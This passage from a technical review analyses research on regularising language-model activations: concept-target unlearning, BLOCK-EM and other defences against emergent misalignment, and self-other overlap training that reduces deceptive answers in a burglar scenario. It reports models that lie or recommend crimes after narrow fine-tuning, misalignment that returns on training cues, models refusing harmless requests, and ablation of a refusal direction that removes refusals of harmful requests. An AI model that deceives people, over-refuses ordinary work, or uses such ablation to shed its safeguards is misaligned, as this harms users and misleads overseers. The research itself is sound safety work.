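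The probe didn't have to be very accurate. It classified only 71 per cent of its validation examples correctly. Even a probe trained on 3 per cent of the available data, with an accuracy of 56 per cent, gave a direction that raised MC1 to 41.7.

Keeping the original activation in the target seems to matter more. When Dang and colleagues used the truth direction as the target in RMU, which discards the original activation, MC1 rose only to 39.5.

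### Why a random direction rarely matches a concept

These comparisons depend on the random direction having no meaning of its own. Dang and colleagues prove that this is very likely in a space with many dimensions. If u is equally likely to point in any direction, and v is a fixed concept direction in d dimensions, then

$$P\big(|u \cdot v| \le \varepsilon\big) \;\ge\; 1 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

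Zephyr-7B has 4,096 dimensions. For ε = 0.05, the exponent is −4,095 × 0.0025 / 2, or about −5.12, and the right-hand side is about 0.988, so the absolute cosine is below 0.05 with a probability of at least about 98.8 per cent.

The true figure is closer to 99.9 per cent, since 0.05 is about three times the typical cosine given earlier for this many dimensions. In the 64 dimensions of Fraser's transformer, the formula gives no guarantee for ε = 0.05, and a random direction would fall within that limit less than a third of the time.

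The guarantee covers one concept the researcher names in advance. Among 1,000 concepts, one or two would probably have a cosine above 0.05 with any given random vector. The guarantee also doesn't strictly apply to RMU, which draws each coordinate of u between 0 and 1. None of the coordinates is negative, so two such vectors have a cosine of about 0.75. An RMU vector is still nearly perpendicular to a concept whose positive and negative coordinates roughly balance. Dang and colleagues found that the cosines between random vectors and their directions for truth, sentiment and refusal were small and centred on zero.

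The same property explains why the random vector has to stay fixed during training. If every step used a new vector, the targets would lie at right angles to one another and their effects would mostly cancel. With a fixed vector, WMDP fell to 26.5 and the cosine similarity between the new and original activations was 0.11. With a new vector at each step, WMDP stayed at 53.1 and the cosine similarity was 0.98. CUT also switched between vectors, but each pointed from expert to novice, so their directions were probably similar.

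### Why ablating a random direction barely unlearns

Dang and colleagues expected random ablation to fail because the component it changes is unrelated to any concept. Their other experiments suggest a different reason. They list a value of c for each concept, and if each random run used the same value as the concept run beside it, the results for Zephyr-7B follow a clear pattern.

| c | Concept | WMDP, ablating the concept | WMDP, ablating a random direction | MMLU, ablating a random direction |
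|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Refusal | 36.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 |
| 50 | Truth | 32.9 | 50.2 | 57.7 |
| 68 | Four languages | 30.1 to 33.3 | 47.9 | 58.1 |
| 90 | Stereotyping | 29.8 | 43.8 | 56.8 |
| 120 | Sentiment | 35.4 | 37.7 | 53.8 |

Random ablation removes more knowledge as c increases, and at c = 120 it removes nearly as much as ablating sentiment. How far the activations move therefore seems to matter more for unlearning than the meaning of the direction. An activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length, so multiplying that component by 50 moves the activation by about three quarters of its length, and multiplying it by 120 moves the activation by nearly twice its length. Activations probably have larger components along the concept directions, so the same c moves them further.

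Scale matters for addition too, and more so in deeper layers. Dang and colleagues added the truth direction with a c of 14 at layer 7, 35 at layer 15 and 2,600 at layer 30. WMDP fell to about 30 at both of the deeper layers, but MC1 rose to only 42.0 at layer 15 and fell slightly, to 38.4, at layer 30. A deep layer can therefore work for unlearning but be a poor choice for controlling behaviour.

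### Side effects that a developer may not want

The truth direction is the most attractive case. Other concept directions also changed Zephyr-7B's behaviour, but often in ways few developers would want. The figures below are percentages. The models in the last two columns had also lost most of their WMDP knowledge.

| Direction added | What the test counts | Original | Random direction | Concept direction |
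|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Negative reviews labelled positive | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 |
| Refusal | Harmless requests refused | 8.6 | 9.6 | 37.5 |
| French | Continuations containing French | 22 | 23 | 51 |
| Less stereotyping | Stereotyped words chosen | 52.7 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Country to capital | Correct capitals without an instruction | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |

A model that labels 45 per cent of negative reviews as positive has become worse at sentiment analysis. The original model already reached 91.5 per cent on capitals when the prompt asked for the capital, so the capitals result does not show a new ability. Adding the capitals direction also reduced the model's score on antonyms from 6.1 per cent to zero.

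The effects on refusal were stronger in Llama-3-8B. When Dang and colleagues added the refusal direction, the model refused every harmless request in the test. When they ablated it, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98.1 to 1.9 per cent. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which could miss some refusals or wrongly count other responses, but such errors are unlikely to explain a change this large. They warn that someone could misuse the method by publishing a model that scores lower on WMDP's test of hazardous knowledge but no longer refuses harmful requests.

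None of these tests uses the biology and cybersecurity texts on which the forget loss acts. If the two-part loss had worked exactly as intended, adding a concept to the model's activations on papers about viruses would not affect how it handles film reviews. It does affect this, so fine-tuning changed how the model processes ordinary text, despite the retain term. Dang and colleagues present this effect as control over behaviour, but it is also evidence that the loss is less selective than its formula suggests.

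Dang and colleagues also tried ordinary steering, adding the truth vector while the model ran, without fine-tuning. TruthfulQA scores improved, but as they made the vector larger, WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. The vector acted on every prompt, so it couldn't remove hazardous knowledge while leaving general knowledge intact.

### Damage to answers and nearby knowledge

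RMU's random target often makes a model produce gibberish on hazardous questions. This could be tolerable when someone asks how to make a weapon, but hazardous words also appear in legitimate questions. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single word from the forget set in an otherwise ordinary question can make these models misbehave. The paper compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, and proposes adding random noise as a defence.

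Li and colleagues found the greatest damage in the subjects closest to those they had removed. With CUT, Zephyr-7B kept most of its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Their retain set of general Wikipedia articles gave the model little information about how hazardous virology differs from ordinary virology. They had also collected harmless texts on the same subjects, but CUT worked better without them, because texts so close to the forget set could teach the removed knowledge again.

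A model's MMLU score can fail to reflect serious damage to its other abilities. In one of Dang and colleagues' runs, adding a random direction to Mistral-7B reduced its MMLU score from 59.6 to 51.3. When they asked the same model to label positive film reviews, it answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93 per cent of them. The original model had always given one of the two answers.

The loss of general knowledge can also grow with the strength of the added behaviour. Dang and colleagues took a direction from prompts that included five solved mathematics problems and added it to Qwen2.5-7B. Without any examples in the prompt, the model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 10.1 to 47.2 per cent, still far below the 81.8 per cent that the original model reached with the examples. MMLU fell from 71.8 to 58.7, and WMDP fell from 64.4 only as far as 41.6. The retain weight in this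 run was 1 instead of 1,200, which may explain much of the lost general knowledge.

A meaningful target can at least make the answers more readable. Dang and colleagues asked another language model to compare pairs of outputs for grammar. Models with a concept target often gave more grammatical answers to WMDP questions than those with a random target, but less grammatical answers to MMLU questions, perhaps because the concept direction overlaps with others the model needs for ordinary subjects.

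LUNAR (Shen et al., 2025) was an earlier attempt to get coherent answers. It redirects forget-set activations towards those the model has when it can't answer, for example when a question is about something fictitious. This is meant to make the model say fluently that it doesn't know.

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) tested LUNAR on Llama-3.1-8B as a comparison for its own method. The task was to make the model forget particular real-world subjects, such as a named person. After LUNAR, the model still named the subject it was meant to forget on 56 per cent of prompts. Its perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token, rose by 33 per cent. The paper's own method reduced naming to 1.1 per cent with almost no change in perplexity. But the LUNAR figures come from a single run by researchers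 with a competing method, so they are weak evidence of how well LUNAR can work when carefully tuned.

### Whether a retain loss can protect other knowledge

*Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that RMU and LUNAR share a basic weakness. Their retain term is soft, meaning that it penalises changes to retained activations without ruling them out. Training will therefore damage those activations somewhat if this lowers the forget loss by more than it raises the retain term. The term also covers only the texts in the retain set, so it can be almost zero while the model gets worse at something those texts don't involve.

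Zhai and colleagues leave the weights alone and correct activations while the model runs. At each chosen layer, they compute a correction from the activation h at the last token of the prompt:

$$\text{correction} = \alpha\, M h \qquad\qquad M = \Delta P$$

The matrix P removes the part of h that lies in directions used by a set of prompts whose activations should be preserved. For those prompts, Ph is close to zero, and so is the correction, whatever Δ is. The method then sets Δ to move activations on forget-set questions away from the memorised answer and towards "I don't know". Both matrices are computed from direct formulas, without training.

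For example, suppose two prompts about knowledge to keep have activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a question about knowledge to forget has (0.6, 0, 0.8). P keeps only the third coordinate, so the two prompts get no correction, while the question gets whatever correction Δ assigns to (0, 0, 0.8).

Zhai and colleagues report that Nullify matched or beat established methods at forgetting facts about fictitious authors and the contents of news articles, on two benchmarks, with almost no loss of general ability. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also uses a projection to separate forgetting from retained knowledge. In tests on WMDP with Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, its method reduced biology and cybersecurity accuracy more than RMU did, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

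This protects the kept prompts better than a penalty does, but not completely. If there are enough varied prompts to keep, their activations extend in every direction, and no direction is left for the correction. Nullify therefore uses the directions in which those activations are smallest, so the correction to the kept prompts is close to zero but not exactly zero. A new prompt that differs from all those in the keep set can also receive some of the correction. In the example above, an ordinary question with the activation (0, 0.9, 0.3) would get three eighths of the correction meant for the question to be forgotten.

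## Holding selected features still during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model trained to give wrong financial advice, for instance, may start to lie or recommend crimes when asked about something else. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, in the insecure-code experiment that partly motivated Fraser's work. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6 per cent on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

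The rate also depends on the model and the training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It also found that models learn the task before they become misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of task performance. Early stopping is probably the easiest defence, but it requires a developer to test for misalignment during training.

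*Follow up experiments on preventative steering* describes how a model can fit bad data by learning either the specific task or something broader. If these use different internal features, a developer can penalise changes to the features behind the broader change and leave the rest free. The penalty is meant to keep part of the model as it was, unlike the methods that redirect activations to a new target.

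### How BLOCK-EM chooses features

The fullest test of this idea is by Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on the output of layer 20 of the model's 32 layers. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on wrong financial advice with no protection, so that it became misaligned. They then compared this copy with the original on 44 prompts that had nothing to do with finance, and chose features in three stages:

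1. **Activation shift.** They measured how much each feature's average activation differed between the two models. They kept the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. **Induce-and-repair steering.** A feature can change during fine-tuning without causing any misbehaviour. To test for a causal role, they steered the original model along each feature in the direction of its shift and checked whether misalignment appeared. They also steered the misaligned model the opposite way and checked whether misalignment fell. They kept up to 40 rising and 40 falling features.
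3. **Calibrated ranking.** Some features need stronger steering than others, and strong steering can produce nonsense. For each remaining feature, they found the greatest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less, then ranked the features by their effect at that strength. They kept the top 20.

The basic score adds the two effects. If steering along a feature raises the original model's misalignment from 0 to 15 per cent and lowers the misaligned model's from 40 to 25 per cent, the feature scores 30 points. For the main results, Ustaomeroglu and Qu changed the last stage to require both effects but rank features only by the second. They report that this change made no meaningful difference.

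The search takes far more work than the fine-tuning. With one answer per prompt, the second stage needs 44,000 answers, and the third can need about 100,000 more. Another language model grades all of them. The fine-tuning took fewer than 100 steps. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have published their feature lists, so developers who use the same model and SAE can skip the search.

### A one-sided penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then fine-tuned the original model again with an added loss. At each token of a training answer, they computed the value fₖ of each chosen feature in the model being trained, and its value in a frozen reference model reading the same text. The loss is

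$$\Omega_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t} \left[ \sum_{k \in K^+} \max\big(0,\; f_k - f_k^{\text{ref}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max\big(0,\; f_k^{\text{ref}} - f_k\big)^2 \right]$$

K⁺ contains the features that rose in the misaligned copy, K⁻ contains those that fell, and 𝔼 is the average over training texts and answer tokens. The penalty applies only when a feature moves in the direction associated with misalignment. The next table shows this for two imaginary features.

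| Feature | Reference value | Value during fine-tuning | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which rises with misalignment | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3² = 0.09 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B, which falls with misalignment | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If A rises to 0.8 and B falls to 1.0 at the same token, the penalty there is 0.13.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu multiplied this loss by weights as high as 100,000. Such large weights make sense because the shifts are small and squaring makes them smaller still. If one feature rises by 0.01 at every answer token, the loss is 0.0001, but a weight of 13,000 raises it to 1.3, roughly a language model's ordinary loss per token.

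The penalty applies to every training example, so nobody has to label individual texts. It is selective only about which features move and in which direction. It also requires running the frozen model on each training text.

### What the penalty achieved

Each fine-tuning run made one pass over 5,900 examples from one domain. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the resulting models on 29 prompts that they had not used to choose features, and two language models judged the responses. They also measured in-domain performance, meaning how often the model gave the bad advice it was trained to give. The test is demanding because the model has to keep giving bad advice on one subject without becoming bad in general.

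Without the penalty, misalignment on financial advice was 40 per cent. A penalty weight of 1,000 cut it to 21 per cent with almost no increase in incoherent answers. A weight of 100,000 cut it to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were then incoherent.

Holding the same 20 features still also reduced misalignment in six other domains: health, law, careers, education, cars and insecure code. At a penalty weight of 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93 per cent relative to fine-tuning without the penalty. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and in-domain performance fell by 4.14 per cent in relative terms. Features chosen from a model trained on bad health advice could also be used to reduce misalignment in one trained on bad financial advice. This suggests that different kinds of bad data cause misalignment partly through the same features, so a developer may not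 need to search for new features for each dataset.

The added loss doesn't train the layers after layer 20. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, misalignment on financial advice fell from 38 to 3 per cent and incoherence stayed near its original level, even at a loss weight of 50,000. Some of the incoherence in the main experiment may therefore have come from later layers adapting to the constrained activations. Repeating the whole procedure on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B also reduced misalignment substantially.

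These tests used general prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a model can pass such tests after common interventions, such as further training on harmless data, but misbehave again when a prompt contains cues from its training. The 93 per cent figure doesn't rule this out for BLOCK-EM.

### Which parts of the method matter

Ustaomeroglu and Qu changed one part of the method at a time, and the results support their way of choosing features:

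- Penalising 20 random features didn't reduce misalignment. Penalising the 20 with the largest shifts, without the steering tests, reduced it only partly.
- Randomly swapping features between K⁺ and K⁻ made the penalty much weaker, as did using only one of the two groups.
- Misalignment fell sharply once the set contained about 13 features. The three features added just before this drop had little effect by themselves, so the size of the set seems to matter more than any one of them.
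- Moving the whole procedure to the last layer worked much less well. But the SAE there came from the base version of Llama, before its training as a chat model, which may explain some of the difference.

Larger sets of features can work better, but a large weight on a large set can destabilise training. In one version, Ustaomeroglu and Qu combined candidates from several misaligned models and kept 42 features. Misalignment fell by at least 95 per cent across the six domains, and the models improved at the narrow task. The size of that improvement is uncertain, because the paper gives both 25 and 40 per cent for the same weight.

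Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared BLOCK-EM with four other defences:

- a KL penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities close to the reference model's
- inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, so that the model has less reason to adopt it generally
- preventative steering, which adds a direction for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning
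- ordinary steering after fine-tuning.

For a given loss of in-domain performance, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than any of the methods it was compared with. This is good evidence for targeting features, although the comparison comes from the paper that introduced BLOCK-EM and omits a strong competitor, mixing carefully chosen good examples into the training data.

### Misalignment returns with longer training

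When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass over the data, misalignment gradually came back, even with strong penalties. It reached about 32 per cent after two passes with a penalty weight of 3,000. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the chosen features were still not moving in the forbidden direction, and the misalignment came from other changes in the model.

They considered three explanations. One was that the SAE's features had changed meaning, so the penalty no longer acted on the right thing. The SAE could still reconstruct the layer's activations accurately, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because an SAE can do so even if the role of a few features has changed.

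Misalignment still returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the layers after layer 20, so it didn't require changes there. They also tested whether the later layers had learned to produce misalignment by themselves, using activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while both process the same text. For each new token, they replaced the misaligned model's activation at layer 20 with the original model's. Misalignment fell to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2 per cent refusals, even though the later layers were still the misaligned model's.

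This leaves the explanation they favour, that the earlier layers had learned to carry misalignment through features outside the chosen set. A further patching test also supports this, because replacing only the prompt's activations before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than replacing them after it.

They then repeated the feature search on the model in which misalignment had returned and found 20 new features at layer 20. These had an average steering score of 14 points, compared with 24 for the original set. Blocking a larger set of 100 features, drawn from both searches, kept misalignment lower during long training but didn't eliminate it.

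This is unsurprising, because twenty features can constrain at most 20 of the 4,096 dimensions at that layer, and training still rewards any change that helps the model give bad advice. BLOCK-EM blocks some of these changes but doesn't provide an alternative. An anchor gives a concept a place where the model is allowed to represent it, which might reduce the pressure to build a copy elsewhere. Fraser's experiments haven't tested this.

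### Holding the whole activation still

A developer could avoid the search for features by penalising every change to the activations. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a penalty of this kind called LDIFS, which other researchers had designed to stop models from forgetting concepts during fine-tuning:

$$\Omega_{\text{distance}} = \sum_{\ell,\,t} \big\lVert h_{\ell,t}(x) - h^{\text{ref}}_{\ell,t}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

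The sum covers every token t and every fifth layer ℓ. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four kinds of subtly bad answers and compared several defences. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers for two of the datasets. A good defence keeps the "general" figure low and the "in-domain" figure high.

| Defence | Legal, general | Legal, in-domain | Medical, general | Medical, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
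| None | 25.3 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| Distance penalty (LDIFS) | 26.8 | 22.0 | 20.2 | 51.3 |
| KL penalty | 2.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| Preventative steering | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 29.7 |
| Selected good examples | 0.8 | 21.7 | 1.5 | 52.4 |

The distance penalty had almost no effect at any of the five weights tested, from 0.01 to 1. It also didn't hinder the narrow learning, so it was probably too weak to constrain the model much. We therefore can't infer much about what a much larger weight would do. A strong penalty would have an obvious drawback, because it would penalise changes on the same examples the model is supposed to learn from.

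The KL penalty has that drawback too, since it prevented most of the misalignment but also blocked much of the narrow learning. In another test, Kaczér and colleagues taught models algebra with the meanings of the symbols swapped, so that "+" might mean "multiply". The models solved 30 to 38 per cent of the swapped problems after ordinary fine-tuning and about as many with the distance penalty, but at most 1 per cent with the KL penalty. The KL penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

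The best overall method added ordinary question-and-answer pairs to the training data instead of constraining activations. Kaczér and colleagues chose pairs that misaligned models predicted much less well than the original model did, and removed those in which the model refused to answer. Adding 5 per cent of such data cut general misalignment by an average of 94 per cent and left the narrow learning intact. Its main weakness was that 15 per cent of general answers were incoherent after the legal training, compared with 6 per cent for preventative steering and 23 per cent for fine-tuning with no defence.

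### Holding activations still on other texts

The conflict with narrow learning should be smaller if the penalty applies to different texts from those the model is learning. A 2025 benchmark of what its creators call selective generalisation included a penalty like this among seven methods. The aim was to gain a new ability without also picking up unwanted behaviour, using only a small set of examples of good behaviour. The penalty was the squared change in activations on those examples, averaged over all the layers:

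$$\Omega_{\text{good}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in A} \left[ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\ell=1}^{N} \big\lVert h_\ell(x) - h^{\text{ref}}_\ell(x) \big\rVert^2 \right]$$

Here A is the set of good examples and N is the number of layers. This is close to the retain term in RMU, applied at every layer.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, with about 300 examples of good behaviour. In another, they taught Gemma 2B to find greatest common divisors, using data in which any answer the user proposed was correct. Gemma got better at mathematics but also learned to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities.

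A KL penalty on the good examples gave a better trade-off between ability and good behaviour than the activation penalty and the other more elaborate methods, possibly because it lets the model reorganise its activations as long as its outputs stay the same. The activation penalty penalises even harmless changes. None of the methods removed the trade-off.

Simply adding the good examples to the training data wasn't enough in this benchmark, although a similar number worked well for Kaczér and colleagues. The quality of the examples may explain the difference. The answers in the benchmark's medical experiment came from a dataset of human preferences, and some were good only compared with a worse alternative. The range of situations the examples covered also mattered. In the mathematics experiment, examples of disagreeing with users about capital cities didn't stop the model from agreeing with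 wrong answers about common divisors. Choosing texts instead of features therefore avoids searching through an SAE but requires finding examples that cover enough situations.

### Removing a concept throughout fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is stricter than a penalty. Researchers find directions for an unwanted concept, then remove them from the activations every time the model processes a training example:

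$$h' = h - V V^{\top} h$$

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions. This is the same operation as suppressing a subspace, but it happens during training, so the model has to learn the task without using those directions. There is no penalty weight to tune, and training can't reduce the task loss by allowing a small penalty.

Nadaf's experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct shows a possible drawback of this. Nadaf had the model read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small subspace, which Nadaf fixed before any fine-tuning on bad data. Removing this subspace at three layers throughout fine-tuning cut general misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 per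 cent.

But the narrow behaviour disappeared too, its score falling from 0.902 to 0. Giving reckless advice on one subject may depend on the model's general representation of a reckless speaker. If so, removing that representation can't prevent the general behaviour without also preventing the narrow one. Nadaf also points out that the scores for narrow and general behaviour come from the same alignment rating, so they would tend to fall together anyway. When Nadaf used the same removal while fine-tuning on harmless data, the model learned its task fully.

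BLOCK-EM kept nearly all of the narrow behaviour, perhaps because it lets each feature stay at its normal value, whereas Nadaf's method removes the subspace. The two experiments used different models and measures, so this comparison is only suggestive.

When and where the subspace was removed also mattered. Removing it while an already misaligned model answered questions prevented only 36 per cent of the misalignment. In another test, Nadaf removed the subspace from the gradients of the weights that write to the residual stream, instead of from the activations. The misalignment rate was 26.6 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent without this step. Preventing those weights from being updated along a direction therefore doesn't stop the model from using it.

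### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering looks backwards at first, because it adds the unwanted trait while the model learns. It uses a persona vector, which is a steering vector for a character trait such as malice or sycophancy. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, researchers can derive one automatically from a description of the trait, using the usual difference between average activations. During fine-tuning, they add a multiple of this vector v to the activations at one layer:

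$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Suppose that fitting the bad data requires an activation to have a component of 3 along v, and that this component is 0 in the original model. If the developer adds a vector that provides the 3 during training, the weights don't have to change to produce it, and the component returns to 0 when the developer removes the vector. If the developer instead subtracted 3 during training, the weights would have to produce 6 to fit the data, and the component would be 6 once the subtraction stopped.

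Nadaf describes a result by Drake and Eberstadt that fits this simple calculation. Steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. A developer who got the sign wrong could therefore make misalignment worse.

Preventative steering changes the activations without adding a loss, so it isn't strictly a regulariser. A projection penalty would leave the activations unedited and add a loss for changes in their component along v. This would hold one direction still, as BLOCK-EM does with 20 features, and could likewise leave the model able to use other directions.

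In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, preventative steering with a vector for evil reduced general misalignment by an average of 97 per cent. It also prevented much of the narrow learning on three of the four datasets, all except insecure code. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, bad answers to medical questions fell from 64 to 3 per cent. This would be useful if the bad data were included by accident, but it doesn't meet the stricter goal of allowing only the narrow behaviour. In ordinary fine-tuning on the harmless tasks they tried, the vector did no harm, and scores on the Faroese questions rose from 41 to 49 per cent.

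It failed badly in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66 to 91 per cent. With the evil vector added at a strength of 1, accuracy stayed at 66 per cent, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38 per cent. This is probably because the model has to write its own answers while the vector distorts its activations, and if few of those answers are right, it has little to learn from.

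A persona vector may also affect behaviour that has little to do with the trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination, meaning made-up facts, and used preventative steering against it. Even at the highest strength, the models showed the trait at a rate of at least 70 per cent. But the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one safety test, HarmBench, fell much further:

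| Model | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The vector for hallucination thus changed refusals more than it changed hallucination. This happened to make the models safer, perhaps by undoing damage from the fine-tuning data, which seemed to have weakened refusals considerably. With a sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and the safety tests gave conflicting results. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 59 per cent of the unsafe requests in one test, up from 42 per cent, while its score for harmful answers on another test improved slightly. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed these effects. Each figure comes from a single run, which makes the smaller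 changes uncertain, but the drops on HarmBench are too large and consistent across models to dismiss.

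## Training a model to represent paired inputs alike

Most of the losses described so far need a direction, a subspace or a set of features to act on. A pairing loss doesn't. The developer chooses two inputs that differ in one respect and trains the model to give them the same activations:

$$\Omega_{\text{pair}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x')} \left[ \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(\ell,\,t,\,t') \in S} \big\lVert h_{\ell,t}(x) - h_{\ell,t'}(x') \big\rVert^2 \right]$$

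Here x and x′ are the two inputs, and S lists the layers and matching token positions at which to compare them. This loss compares the representations of two inputs, whereas penalties that keep a model close to a reference model compare two models on the same input.

Suppose a plain question gives the activation (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the same question with flattery gives (0.6, 0.8, 0.5). The loss is 0.25, and its gradient is nonzero only in the third coordinate, even though nobody specified that flattery was represented there.

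The choice of pairs alone therefore determines which differences the loss penalises, and mistakes in it are serious. Accidental differences tend to cancel in a steering vector, which averages over many pairs, but they can't cancel in this loss because it squares them. If the flattering prompts are also more formal, the loss penalises the effect of formality as well.

The formula also doesn't determine where the two activations meet. Either can move towards the other, or both can move somewhere new. A developer can take one activation from a frozen copy of the model so that only the other can move.

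### Self-other overlap

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) used a pairing loss to reduce deception. Self-other overlap is the similarity between a model's activations when it reasons about itself and when it reasons about someone else. The idea comes from neuroscience, where studies have found more self-other overlap in unusually altruistic people and less in people with psychopathic traits.

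Their test scenario puts the model in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room holds a cheap object and the other an expensive one, which the model and Bob both want to steal. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the model counts as deceptive if it recommends the room with the cheap one.

For training, they wrote three pairs of prompt templates and filled in different objects. In one prompt of each pair, "you" plan to steal an object and must suggest a room to yourself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and you must suggest a room to him. The training prompts don't describe what is in the rooms or include an answer.

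The loss was the mean squared difference between the two prompts' activations at the output of one attention layer (layer 19 in Mistral 7B, 20 in Gemma 2 27B and 57 in CalmeRys 78B). They trained a small set of added weights with five random seeds for each model, which took about 65 minutes in total. The only alternative they tested was a prompt asking the model to be honest to Bob. The first four rows of the table give the percentage of deceptive answers, averaged over the five seeds for the trained models.

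| Test | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, original model | 73.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar, honesty prompt | 73.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar, after training | 17.3 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Treasure hunt, before and after | 100 → 99.7 | 100 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 |
| General ability (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |

The treasure hunt wasn't part of the training, so the two larger models learned something that carried over to a new story, but Mistral didn't. In another new scenario, an escape room, Mistral's rate fell from 98.8 to 59.2 per cent, while the larger models' rates again fell close to zero. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent for Mistral, so its starting rate seems to depend on details of the test.

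### Whether the training changed a self/other distinction

A thief choosing a room for himself would choose the one with the expensive object. If training makes "suggest a room to Bob" resemble "suggest a room to yourself", the model should send Bob there too. Carauleanu and colleagues intended this mechanism, but a model that had only learned to name the room with the most desirable object would give the same answers. That rule works in every deception scenario they used, including the escape room, where the desirable object is the key. A scenario in which Bob wants the cheap object would distinguish the two explanations, because an honest model would name the room with the cheap object.

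Two sample answers from Mistral fit the simpler rule better. After training, the model honestly directed Bob to the room with the espresso machine, but its explanation was still about misleading people. It said the plastic fork in the other room was "a decoy to mislead others", and it gave a similar reason in the second example.

The internal measurements also leave the question open. The distance between self and other activations in the feed-forward layers fell by 27 per cent in Mistral and 47 per cent in CalmeRys. It didn't change in Gemma, although deception fell by more than 90 points. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured Gemma's attention layers, where the distance fell from 11 to 7.67. But the loss acts directly on the output of an attention layer, and the measurement prompts closely resembled the training prompts. These figures show that training at least partly achieved its immediate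 target, but not that the model's general representation of itself changed.

The "Perspectives" scenario tested whether the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. The model and Bob each find the same kind of object in a different room, and the model has to say where Bob thinks the object is. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent for two models and fell to 95.2 per cent for CalmeRys. These results are reassuring about side effects, but they also suggest that any change in the self/other distinction was narrow. They don't rule out the simpler rule, because both rooms contain the desirable object.

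A useful control would be to train on pairs that swap Bob for Alice and don't mention the model. If deception fell as much as it did with the self/other pairs, the self/other distinction couldn't be the cause. Ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers to the burglar question would show whether the pairing adds anything.

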